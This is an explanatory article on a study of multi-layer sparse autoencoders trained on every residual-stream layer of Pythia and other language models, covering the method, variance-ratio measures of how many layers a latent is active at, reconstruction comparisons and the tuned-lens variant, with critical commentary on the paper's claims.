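# Multi-layer sparse autoencoders for the residual stream: the study by Lawson, Farnik, Houghton and Aitchison

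## How one sparse autoencoder was trained on every layer

A multi-layer sparse autoencoder (MLSAE) is a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals how the network arrives at its output. An MLSAE breaks the numbers that a language model computes at each layer into a few learned components, drawn from a single set shared by all layers. Tim Lawson, Lucy Farnik, Conor Houghton and Laurence Aitchison of the University of Bristol introduced the design in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They posted the first version on 6 September 2024, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in Singapore in April 2025.

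### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the smallest model the Bristol group studied), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, a small ordinary neural network that works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector.

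The running total is the residual stream. For token $t$ after layer $\ell$ it is

$$x_{t,\ell} = x_{t,0} + \sum_{m=1}^{\ell} u_{t,m}$$

where $x_{t,0}$ is the vector that the token started with and $u_{t,m}$ is everything that layer $m$ added. The value $x_{t,\ell}$ is the activation vector for that token at that layer, so a model with six layers produces six activation vectors per token.

Because the residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, there is reason to expect information in it to last. Suppose the second layer adds a direction $v$ whenever a token is part of a person's name. Then $v$ stays in the total after every later layer unless one of them adds something that cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) says more generally that information, once added, "persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it".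 Lawson and colleagues therefore expected a learned feature to switch on at a token at whatever layer first computes it, and to remain active in the layers after that.

It was a sensible default, but it wasn't guaranteed to hold. Elhage and colleagues developed their framework on toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they had already seen signs that fuller models delete information from the residual stream. Some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they detect a direction and add its negative. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this frees up space in a crowded residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per dimension could already have added to it.

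### Sparse autoencoders and the matching problem

The individual numbers in an activation vector seldom mean anything. A common hypothesis is that a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in the space, with only a few present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover those directions. It is a network with one hidden layer, much wider than its input. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of values, one for each hidden unit, or latent, and nearly all the values are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up one learned direction, the decoder vector, for each active latent. The SAE is trained without labels, only to rebuild its input from a few latents, yet many of the latents are recognisable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe one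 latent for percent signs after numbers and another for adverbs of frequency such as "often".

Researchers usually train an SAE on a single layer, and to cover the whole model they train one per layer. This makes it hard to follow a feature from one layer to the next because, as Paulo and Belrose point out, latents have no inherent order. Reordering the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way renumbers the latents but leaves the SAE otherwise unchanged. Latent 4,000 at layer three therefore has no particular relation to latent 4,000 at layer four, and researchers have to match the two dictionaries. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) does this by searching for the reordering that brings the two sets of decoder weights closest together, and *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) also describes the link between layers with a permutation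 matrix.

Matching latents between two SAEs works only if the SAEs have learned comparable features, and they may not do so even when trained on the same layer. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, with the same data in the same order. Only the random seed for the starting weights differed. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched by encoder or by decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times (1 means identical direction, 0 means unrelated). By this test, 42% of the latents were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. So when a latent at one layer has no partner at the next, the model may have stopped using the feature, or the second SAE may have started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose also concluded that the successful matching of neighbouring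 Gemma 2 layers probably depended on a shared seed, after Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same one.

Two natural tests of whether two latents are the same feature are whether their decoder vectors match and whether they are active on the same inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that these tests are independent of each other. Even in SAEs that reconstruct their inputs perfectly, two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never be active on the same input, or always be active together while their decoder vectors are at right angles.

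An MLSAE uses one encoder and one decoder for all layers, so latent 4,000 has the same weights at layer three as at layer four, and no matching step is needed. This assumes that a given direction has the same meaning throughout the model. Lawson et al. later relaxed that assumption with the tuned lens, a learned correction for each layer.

### The method, from token to loss

Pythia-70m, for example, has six layers and activation vectors of length $d = 512$. The researchers run text through the model and collect each token's activation vector after every layer. They leave out the starting vector $x_{t,0}$ and take the last layer's vector before the model's final normalisation. Each token therefore yields six vectors, and each vector is a separate training example. The researchers had first tried joining a token's vectors from all layers into one long input, but dropped that design because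 it gives only one set of latent values for the whole model.

They standardise each vector to zero mean and unit variance and feed it to the autoencoder, which computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $h$ is the vector of $n$ latent values and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows and $d$ columns, the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $d$ rows and $n$ columns, and the bias $b$ has length $d$. The paper prints the two matrix shapes the other way round and subtracts $b$ after multiplying by $W_{\text{enc}}$, when the lengths no longer match. The form above comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), the OpenAI work whose recipe the Bristol group followed. Row $j$ of the encoder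 is the direction that latent $j$ responds to, and column $j$ of the decoder is its decoder vector, which training rescales to length one after every step.

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. ReLU then zeroes any remaining negative values, though there are almost never any. Older SAEs got their sparsity from a penalty on the sum of the latent values. Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty shrinks every active value towards zero, and that its strength has to be tuned to get the right number of active latents. With TopK, the experimenter sets that number directly.

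The limit $k$ applies separately to each token at each layer. With $k = 32$ and six layers, a token can have up to 192 latent activations. These could come from the same 32 latents, active at every layer, or from 192 different latents, each active at only one layer. The architecture doesn't determine which happens, so we can learn something about the model from the result.

TopK complicates the argument for persistence, because a direction can remain in the residual stream while its latent drops out of the top 32. If later layers add large updates, the whole vector grows, and standardising it shrinks the old contribution relative to the new ones. Other latents can then outrank the original latent, which becomes inactive even though no layer has removed its direction. The expectation that latents stay active therefore depends on later updates being modest in size, as well as on the residual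 stream being additive.

They are not especially modest. Lawson and colleagues measured the average length of the activation vectors in the Pythia models and found that it increases over the layers, as Heimersheim and Turner had reported in 2023. This bears on how to score a reconstruction. The usual score is the mean squared error. Suppose that an SAE misses a tenth of the variance at an early layer and a tenth at a late one, and that the late vectors have a hundred times the variance. The late error then counts a hundred times as much, and training would devote the latents to the last few layers at the expense of the rest. Standardising the inputs does not cure this, because the procedure scales the output back up before measuring the error. The authors therefore used the fraction of variance unexplained,

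$$\mathrm{FVU}(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

which comes to 0.1 at both layers in the example.

A second term in the loss deals with dead latents, those that have stopped being active altogether. They are a serious waste in wide SAEs. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of latents dead when they took no precautions. With two precautions the figure was 7%, even in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. One was to start the encoder and decoder as transposes of each other, so that each latent begins by detecting the direction it adds. The other was an auxiliary loss, and the MLSAE uses both. It counts a latent as dead if no vector from any layer has activated it within the last 10 million tokens. The procedure takes the error that the live latents leave behind, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and has the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest values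 produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of it. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{FVU}(x,\hat{x}) + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

with $\alpha = 1/32$ and $k_{\text{aux}}$ a power of two near $d/2$, which makes it 256 for Pythia-70m. Dead latents thus receive a training signal that pulls them towards whatever the others are missing.

The FVU was used to stop the loss from growing with the scale of the vectors, but the auxiliary term is a plain squared error and still grows with it. In Pythia-70m, Lawson et al. noticed that where more latents were dead, the auxiliary loss was lower and the reconstruction of the last layer was worse. They attributed this to the larger scale of the last layer's inputs.

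### Models, data and cost

Most of the experiments use Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI that come in a range of sizes, which allows a controlled comparison across scale. The study uses the models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Lawson and colleagues added GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B to check that the results did not depend on the choice of family.

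Two settings define an MLSAE: the sparsity $k$ and the expansion factor $R = n/d$, the number of latents divided by the length of the activation vector. The defaults are $k = 32$ and $R = 64$. For Pythia-70m, this gives 32,768 latents, about one in a thousand of which is active for a given token and layer. Lawson et al. also varied $R$ from 1 to 256 and $k$ from 16 to 512, in powers of two.

The researchers trained on 1 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, without its copyrighted Books3 portion and with no text repeated. They extended training to about 2.5 billion tokens for Gemma 2 2B because its scores improved more slowly than the other models'. Each training step used 131,072 tokens, minus the special ones that mark the edges of a text, and every layer supplied the same number of vectors. The researchers ran the language model again for each batch instead of storing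 its activation vectors, which takes more computation but saves a lot of disk space. Most runs took 12 to 24 hours on a single Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The largest took up to three days on an A100, a data-centre card.

In a six-layer model, a billion tokens produce about six billion activation vectors, and the one autoencoder processes all of them. Six single-layer SAEs of the same width would each process a billion vectors, so the total computation is about the same. But one autoencoder has fewer parameters, about 34 million at the default settings for Pythia-70m, compared with about 201 million for six.

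The MLSAE has 32,768 latents for all six layers, whereas six separate SAEs would have that many each, or 196,608 in total. If each latent were used at only one layer, each layer would have only about 5,500 on average. Training therefore favours latents that are useful at several layers, though not necessarily for the same token.

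## At which layers the latents are active

### Similarity between adjacent layers

Before examining the latents, Lawson and colleagues measured how much the residual stream changes from layer to layer. They computed the cosine similarity between each token's activation vectors after adjacent layers and averaged it over 10 million tokens of test text. They had expected layers to make smaller changes in larger models, and the average similarity did rise with size across six Pythia models, the largest of which has 2.8 billion parameters.

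Lawson et al. first subtracted the average vector at each layer. They did this because activation vectors get longer over the layers, but cosine similarity does not depend on length. The subtraction matters more because of anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's activation vectors to point partly in a common direction whatever the token. Two vectors can then be almost parallel without sharing anything specific to the token. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) attributes the similarities between neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which are often close to 1, to anisotropy. Subtracting the average removes much of this common part.

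Some of the remaining similarity comes from addition itself, since each new total contains the old one. Suppose that the starting vector and every layer's update have the same length and are all at right angles to each other. After layer $\ell$ the stream is a sum of $\ell + 1$ such vectors, and its cosine similarity with the stream one layer later is $\sqrt{(\ell+1)/(\ell+2)}$. The average over adjacent layers is 0.88 for a model with six layers, like Pythia-70m, and 0.95 for one with 24, like Pythia-1.4b. Part of the rise in similarity with model size in Pythia may therefore come from the added depth alone. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) uses the similarity expected from accumulation alone as a reference value, and treats only the similarity beyond it as additional redundancy.

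Even when the residual stream activations at adjacent layers are similar, a latent can drop out of the top 32 as newer updates outweigh its direction. In the same example, the first layer's update makes up half of the residual stream's squared length after layer 1 and a seventh after layer 6.

### The heatmaps

The researchers expected many latents to be active at several layers because neighbouring activation vectors were similar. They drew heatmaps with one row per layer and one column per latent, sorted by the latent's average layer. The colour shows the share of a latent's total activity that falls at each layer. Over the 10 million test tokens, most latents were active at several layers, so the heatmaps showed broader bands than the thin staircase that would appear if every latent were active at only one layer. The bands were wider in the larger Pythia models. The heatmaps for GPT-2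 small and Gemma 2 2B looked much like those for Pythia. So did the one for Llama 3.2 3B, except that more of its latents were active only at the first layer.

A second set of heatmaps covers a single prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave". The prompt comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object. Most of the latents active on this prompt were active at only one layer.

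Because the colours show shares, a latent active once in a million tokens looks as prominent as one active all the time. The researchers redrew both sets of heatmaps with the raw totals and saw a similar pattern.

The contrast between the two sets is still partly due to sample size. A latent that is active at only one layer on each token, but at different layers on different tokens, looks narrow in a prompt of about a dozen tokens, where it may be active only once, and wide over 10 million tokens. Separating persistence from this kind of movement requires comparing a latent's spread on each token with its spread over all tokens.

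### Two variance ratios

For this purpose Lawson and colleagues turned each latent's values on a token into a probability distribution over layers. For latent $j$ and token $t$,

$$P(L = \ell \mid T = t, J = j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

where $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the value of the latent for that token at layer $\ell$. A latent with the value 3 at layer two, 1 at layer three and 0 elsewhere has probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. To pool over tokens, they draw the latent $J$ uniformly from all latents, and the token $T$ uniformly from those on which that latent is active at any layer. A rare latent therefore counts as much as a common one. A token on which the latent barely reaches the top 32 counts as much as one on which it has the largest value of all.

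The variance of $L$ measures the spread, and it is zero when all the activity falls at one layer. By the law of total variance, the pooled variance of a latent has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J=j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid T, J=j)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[L \mid T, J=j]\big)$$

The first part is how widely the latent's activity spreads across layers on a single token, averaged over tokens, and the second is how much its average layer varies between tokens. A latent that persists across layers would increase the first part. For example, in a six-layer model, a latent that becomes active at layer 2 and stays equally active through layer 6 has a single-token variance of 2.

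Suppose a "moving latent" in the same model is active only at layer 1 on token A and only at layer 4 on token B. Its average layer over both tokens is 2.5, and each of its two layers is 1.5 away from that, so its pooled variance is $1.5^2 = 2.25$. Its variance on either token alone is 0, so all of the pooled variance comes from the difference between the tokens.

A steady latent, by contrast, divides its activity equally between layers 2 and 3 on both tokens. Its average layer is also 2.5, but its pooled variance is only 0.25, the same as its single-token variance. The moving latent's pooled variance is nine times as large, although only the steady latent is ever active at two layers for the same token.

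Variances grow with the number of layers, so the researchers used ratios to compare models of different depth:

$$\text{aggregate ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}, \qquad \text{single-token ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}$$

The aggregate variance ratio divides the average pooled variance of a latent by the variance over all latents and tokens. It would be 0 if every latent were active at only one layer, and 1 if all latents had the same average layer. The single-token variance ratio is the share of the pooled variance that remains within individual tokens. It would be 0 for the moving latent alone and 1 for the steady latent alone.

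### The results

With the default settings, the aggregate ratio ranged from 54% to 88% across the models and generally rose with model size. The single-token ratio was about 1% to 10%, so differences between tokens account for roughly 90% or more of a typical latent's pooled variance.

In the abstract, Lawson and colleagues describe the pooled variance as "about two orders of magnitude greater" than the variance for a single token. That figure fits only the low end of their range of single-token ratios, since a ratio of 1% corresponds to a factor of 100 and a ratio of 10% to a factor of 10.

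They also report that latents are more often active at multiple layers in larger models, and they call this consistent with the higher similarity between adjacent layers. The two are less closely connected than this suggests, because similar adjacent layers should help a latent stay active on the same token, whereas the aggregate ratio mostly reflects differences between tokens. If single-token spread makes up at most about a tenth of the pooled variance, it can account for at most about nine percentage points of an aggregate ratio of 88%. The rise from 54% to 88% must then come mainly from latents that are active at different layers on different tokens.

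The aggregate ratio also rises with the expansion factor, but entropy, another measure of spread, falls. The rise is a little surprising because an autoencoder with more latents has less need to share them between layers.

### Whether "active at one layer" is the right reading

In a deep model, a latent can have a small single-token ratio and still be active at several layers per token. Activity that is equal at $w$ adjacent layers and zero elsewhere has variance $(w^2-1)/12$, which grows roughly with the square of the width. The following illustrative calculation isn't from the paper. Equal activity at all 24 layers of Pythia-1.4b would have a variance of about 48, so an aggregate ratio of 80% gives a latent a pooled variance of about 38. A single-token ratio of 5% then gives a variance of 1.9, close to the variance of 2 for equal activity at five adjacent layers. A single-token ratio of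 1% fits a width of two or three layers, and 10% fits almost seven.

In a six-layer model, the same 5% does mean a narrow band. Activity spread equally over all six layers has a variance of 2.9. With an aggregate ratio of 54%, the pooled variance is about 1.6, and 5% of that is 0.08. Activity split equally between two neighbouring layers already has a variance of 0.25, so on most tokens, most latents would have to be active at only one layer, or nearly so.

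Averaging adds another ambiguity, because different patterns of activity can give the same ratio. A mean single-token variance of 1.9 could come from latents that usually stay active for five layers, or from latents that are active at one layer on 96% of tokens and at all 24 layers on the other 4%.

Latents that range widely over the layers also account for most of the denominator. In a dictionary that contains only the moving latent and the steady latent, the average single-token variance is 0.125 and the average pooled variance is 1.25. The ratio is therefore 10%, at the top of the reported range, even though half of the latents are active at two layers on every token.

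Variance measures how spread out a latent's active layers are, rather than how many there are. Lawson and colleagues point out that a latent active at the first and last of six layers has a higher variance than one active at three adjacent layers (6.25 against 0.67, with equal activity at each). They accepted this because they expected latents to be active over consecutive layers, and the heatmaps seemed to support this.

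For the deeper models, the evidence that a latent is active at a single layer comes more from the single-prompt heatmaps than from the variance ratios. The heatmaps cover Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b, which both have 24 layers, but those in the main text all use the same sentence about John and Mary. The variance ratios cover 10 million tokens, so they more firmly support the weaker claim that a latent's activity on one token spans a much smaller part of the model than its activity over all tokens.

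### Representation drift

Lawson and colleagues took their results as evidence of representation drift, a change between layers in how the residual stream encodes information, and perhaps also of the growing size of the updates. They suggest that a token's vector at early layers probably encodes mainly the token itself and its position. Attention then brings in information from other tokens, and the vectors at later layers may encode more complex properties of the surrounding text.

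*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives an idea of how such drift affects a fixed encoder. It applied an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, unchanged, to other layers on the same text. The fraction of variance unexplained was 0.14 at layer 8, 0.25 at layer 9, 0.30 at layer 7 and 0.47 at layer 6. At layer 10 it was 1.38, which is worse than replacing every vector with the average.

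Some latents were also active on very different shares of tokens at different layers. One was active on 1–3% of tokens at layer 8 and on 84–99% of the same tokens at layer 10. Another was active on every token in the first 40 positions of a text at layer 6, but on only 6–38% of them at layer 8. A latent that is active on nearly all tokens at one layer and on few at another can hardly represent the same feature at both.

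Training on every layer should make an MLSAE much less prone to such failures, since its encoder has to work at all of them. Still, the experiment shows that a latent can switch on or off between layers because the whole stream has shifted relative to the encoder's fixed directions. So when an MLSAE latent is active at one layer and inactive at the next, the model may still carry the information in another form. The researchers tried to address this possibility with the tuned lens.

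### How the headline claim changed

Lawson and colleagues described their expectations differently in different versions of the paper. In the abstract on their NeurIPS 2024 workshop page, which is almost unchanged from the first version of September 2024, they wrote that they "expected to, and did, find" features active at multiple layers. They added as a further observation that, for a single prompt, a feature is far more likely to be active at only one layer. In the final abstract, dated 24 February 2025, they wrote that they had expected latents to switch on at a token and remain active at later layers, but found that latents are often active at a single layer.

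The two accounts are compatible, because the expectation in the first abstract is about a latent's activity over many tokens, and the one in the final abstract is about a single token. Both expectations remain in the published paper, where the authors still report in the main text that they expected many latents to be active at several layers and confirmed this over 10 million tokens. But the first abstract describes a successful prediction with an unexpected qualification, while the final abstract describes a failed one. The observations behind the two abstracts are much the same, so the surprise in the final version comes partly from which expectation the authors chose to put first.

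The claim about model size became stronger. In the first abstract, the authors reported only that adjacent layers were more similar in larger models, and inferred that more features should be active at multiple layers. By the final version, they could measure this with the aggregate ratio. Their wording on single-layer activity became more cautious, changing from "far more likely" to "often".

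## Comparisons, controls and the limits of the study

Lawson and colleagues trained a single-layer SAE on each layer of Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, with the same settings as the MLSAE, to check whether the MLSAE describes the residual stream about as well as ordinary SAEs do. If it doesn't, the layers at which its latents are active matter little, because a poor dictionary could scatter activity across layers for reasons that have little to do with the language model.

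### Reconstruction

They scored each autoencoder by its FVU and by the loss it adds. To measure added loss, they ran the language model, replaced the activation vectors at one layer with their reconstructions, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. The cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. An increase of 0.5 means that this probability falls by a factor of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, on a geometric average. For Pythia-70m, counting layers from 1, the results were:

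| Layer | FVU, single-layer SAE | FVU, MLSAE | Added loss, single-layer SAE | Added loss, MLSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.182 | 0.161 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.254 | 0.230 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.121 | 0.542 | 0.644 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.104 | 0.499 | 0.502 |
| 5 | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.369 | 0.432 |

Averaged over these layers, the MLSAE leaves about 9% more variance unexplained than the single-layer SAEs and adds about 7% more loss. This is a good result given that all the layers share one set of latents. The researchers describe the MLSAEs for the two larger models as comparable to single-layer SAEs too.

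An SAE trained on one layer works badly at the others. The SAE for layer 1 had an FVU of 0.380 at layer 2 and 0.676 at layer 5, where it added 3.67 to the loss. In Pythia-410m, the FVU changed sharply between the SAEs for the fifth and sixth layers, which suggests that the model's representations can change abruptly as well as gradually.

"Comparable" is a relative claim, though, and single-layer SAEs are themselves lossy. With the default settings, the averages for all eight models were:

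| Model | FVU | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.097 | 0.565 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.106 | 0.432 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.095 | 0.404 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |

An added loss of 0.565 cuts the probability of the correct token to 57% of what it was. For Gemma 2 2B, the probability falls to 23% of what it was, even after the longer training. Replacing one layer does a lot of damage, so the part of the activation vector that the MLSAE misses must contain information that the model uses. A feature could persist in that part without affecting any of the measurements of spread.

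Large losses are common in this field. Gao and colleagues prefer to express added loss as the compute needed to train a model that predicts equally well. When they put an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They also criticise an older score, the share of loss that an SAE recovers relative to setting the activation vector to zero, because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor SAE scores well. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues report both the share recovered and the added loss for single-layer SAEs on Pythia-70m. One of their SAEs recovers 95% of the loss and still adds 0.58, which implies that zeroing the vector adds about 12.

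Across the six layers, the SAEs of Marks and colleagues increase the model's loss by 0.24 to 0.58, with 54 to 108 latents active on average. The MLSAE increases it by less at four of the first five layers, with only 32 active latents, although the test conditions differ. The MLSAE compares less favourably on GPT-2 small. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports losses of 3.32 to 3.57 for single-layer SAEs, against 3.3 for the original model. These SAEs therefore add at most about 0.27, while the MLSAE adds 0.759. The setups may not match here either, and Lawson et al. trained no single-layer SAEs of their own on GPT-2, Gemma or Llama.

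FVU predicts added loss poorly across models. Llama 3.2 3B has the highest FVU of the eight models and the lowest added loss. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues likewise found that residual-stream SAEs add more loss than SAEs for attention or MLP outputs, at roughly similar FVU. They suspect this is because every later layer depends on the residual stream, so even small errors there can do harm.

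The comparison with single-layer SAEs leaves out the last layer. Lawson and colleagues say its vectors represent only the model's next-token predictions, so they expected a different structure that could distort the comparison. But the last layer may be where the MLSAE does worst. If the average of 0.565 for Pythia-70m covers all six layers of the same autoencoder, the last layer must add about 1.4, more than twice as much as any other. The same arithmetic gives the last layer an FVU of only about 0.04. The single-layer SAE of Marks and colleagues adds 0.55 at that layer, with 72 active latents. The MLSAE is also trained on the last layer, and the variance ratios include it, so its unusual vectors affect the main results.

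### Near-copies of the same latent

A shared dictionary could produce single-layer activity simply by duplicating latents. If the MLSAE learned six near-copies of a latent for percent signs, one for each layer, each copy would be active at only one layer even if the model kept the feature throughout. Over 10 million tokens, most latents are spread widely across layers, which counts against the strictest version of this explanation, where each copy stays at its own layer on every token.

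To test for copies, Lawson and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder vectors and compared the results with two artificial sets of vectors. The first set contained independent random vectors, whose similarities centre on zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.044 for Pythia-70m. For the second, they drew fewer random vectors, made one copy of each per layer, and added independent noise to every copy. Two copies of a vector $v$ therefore have the form $v + \epsilon_1$ and $v + \epsilon_2$. Because the noise is as large as $v$, $v$ makes up half of each copy's squared length, and the copies have a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

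The real decoder vectors resembled the random set much more closely than the noisy copies. Their similarities were slightly higher than the random set's, with slightly heavier tails, but they had far fewer highly similar pairs than the noisy copies, which formed a second peak near 0.5. That peak is visible only on a logarithmic scale, because even if every latent in a six-layer model had five copies, only about one pair in 6,500 would consist of copies.

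The average similarity of each latent to its nearest neighbour is easier to interpret, because it does not mix the copies with millions of unrelated pairs. Lawson et al. report it as a measure of feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary divides one feature among several latents. For Pythia-70m, the average is 0.275, with a standard deviation of 0.084. A rough calculation from the dimensions gives about 0.18 for random vectors, and the noisy copies would score at least 0.5. A typical latent therefore has no near-copy, though a small minority may. The average falls to 0.180 for Pythia-1.4b, but the value for random vectors also falls, to about 0.10, because random vectors are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions.

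Neither measurement can detect a feature whose direction rotates between layers. If a model encodes "part of a name" in one direction at layer 2 and in a nearly perpendicular direction at layer 5, the MLSAE needs two latents for it, and their cosine similarity is close to zero, as it would be for two unrelated latents. One could look for such pairs by checking which latents regularly replace each other from layer to layer on the same tokens, but Lawson and colleagues don't report doing this.

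### The tuned lens

Rotation matters because the MLSAE assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. The first version of the paper listed this assumption as a limitation, along with the study's coverage of only two small models. The final version extended the study to eight models. The wider range also changed a central number, the single-token variance ratio, from about 1% in an earlier version that covered only Pythia models to 1–10% in the final one. The earlier figure probably explains why the final abstract still mentions two orders of magnitude.

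They addressed the shared-basis assumption with the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each layer $\ell$, the lens has a matrix $W_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, and it transforms the activation vector before the encoder:

$$x'_\ell = x_\ell + W_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell$$

After the decoder, the inverse transformation turns the output $\hat{x}'_\ell$ back into an ordinary activation vector:

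$$\hat{x}_\ell = (I + W_\ell)^{-1}(\hat{x}'_\ell - b_\ell)$$

The lens is meant to bring all layers closer to the form that the final layer uses. In the rotating feature example, it could map both directions for "part of a name" to the same one, so a single latent could cover layers 2 and 5. The researchers therefore expected more latents to be active at several layers.

With the lens, they found less sharing by the aggregate ratio, which stayed between 37% and 41% as they varied the expansion factor, compared with at least 54% without the lens at the default settings. The single-token ratio rose, but part of the rise may be arithmetic because its denominator is the average pooled variance. If the overall variance stays the same, a fall in the aggregate ratio from 54% to 40% raises the single-token ratio by about a third, with no change in how widely latents spread on each token. The heatmaps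 showed a modest increase in multi-layer activity.

The lens's training may explain the disappointing result. Belrose and colleagues trained it to make the predictions read from each layer match the model's final predictions, so there was almost no training signal to align features that matter for later computation but have little direct effect on the next token. The single-layer SAEs also suggest that the lens did not bring the layers into a common code, because a common code should have made it easier to use one layer's SAE on another. For Pythia-70m, applying the layer 5 SAE to layer 1 added 3.71 to the loss without the lens and 8.73 with it.

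The effect on the MLSAE's own added loss was uneven:

| Model | FVU, standard | FVU, tuned lens | Added loss, standard | Added loss, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.097 | 0.030 | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.432 | −0.080 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.414 | 0.827 |

The FVU improved for all three models, but Lawson et al. measured it on the transformed vectors, before undoing the lens. If the lens shrinks a direction tenfold, undoing it stretches any error along that direction tenfold. A small error can therefore be large when the vector goes back into the model, which may have happened in Pythia-410m.

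Taken literally, the negative value for Pythia-160m means that the model predicts text better from a lossy reconstruction than from its own activation vectors. In Pythia-70m, the lens MLSAE changed the loss by −1.677 at layer 1 and by +1.180 at layer 4. The value at layer 1 would mean a more than fivefold increase in the probability of the correct token, which is hard to believe. Lawson et al. call the negative values surprising. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictions move from the original ones, for better or worse, did not improve for Pythia-70m. The lens results are therefore weak evidence about persistence. They suggest that this particular correction is not enough, but a map that aligned features instead of predictions might give a different result.

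### Entropy and the number of active layers

Lawson and colleagues also checked the aggregate ratio against two other measures of spread. One is the entropy of a latent's activity over the layers,

$$H = -\sum_\ell p_\ell \ln p_\ell$$

divided by $\ln n_L$, its value when activity is equal at all $n_L$ layers. Here $p_\ell$ is the share of the latent's activity at layer $\ell$. The other measure is the share of layers at which a latent is active on more than 10,000 of the 10 million test tokens.

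As the expansion factor $R$ grows, both measures fall while the aggregate ratio rises. They can diverge because variance depends on the distance between layers and entropy does not. In a six-layer model, equal activity at layers 2 to 5 has a variance of 1.25 and a normalised entropy of 0.77, whereas equal activity at layers 1 and 6 has a variance of 6.25 and an entropy of 0.39. Wider dictionaries may contain more latents that are active at a few distant layers, which would not fit well with Lawson et al.'s expectation of activity at consecutive layers. Alternatively, the variance over all latents, which is the denominator of the aggregate ratio, may change with $R$.

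The count of active layers is the weakest of the three measures, and Lawson et al. acknowledge that it depends strongly on the threshold. With the default settings for Pythia-70m, 32 of the 32,768 latents are active for each token at each layer, so the average latent is active on about 9,800 tokens per layer, just below the cutoff of 10,000. Doubling $R$ halves that average. The count then tends to fall because each latent is active less often, even if its spread over the layers stays the same.

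Only one of the three measures supports the claim that a larger dictionary increases multi-layer activity. The trend with model size has better support, since the normalised entropy also rises slightly in larger Pythia models. According to the paper's text, the count of active layers falls with model size, but according to a figure caption it shows no clear trend. Both extra measures pool each latent's activity over many tokens, so they do not test the main finding about single tokens. That finding still depends on the single-token ratio and the heatmaps for one sentence.

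### Limits of the design

In their conclusion, Lawson and colleagues call representation drift "a significant obstacle" to finding meaningful computational variables with SAEs. This is a reasonable reading of the results, but a latent can be inactive without the model changing how it represents information.

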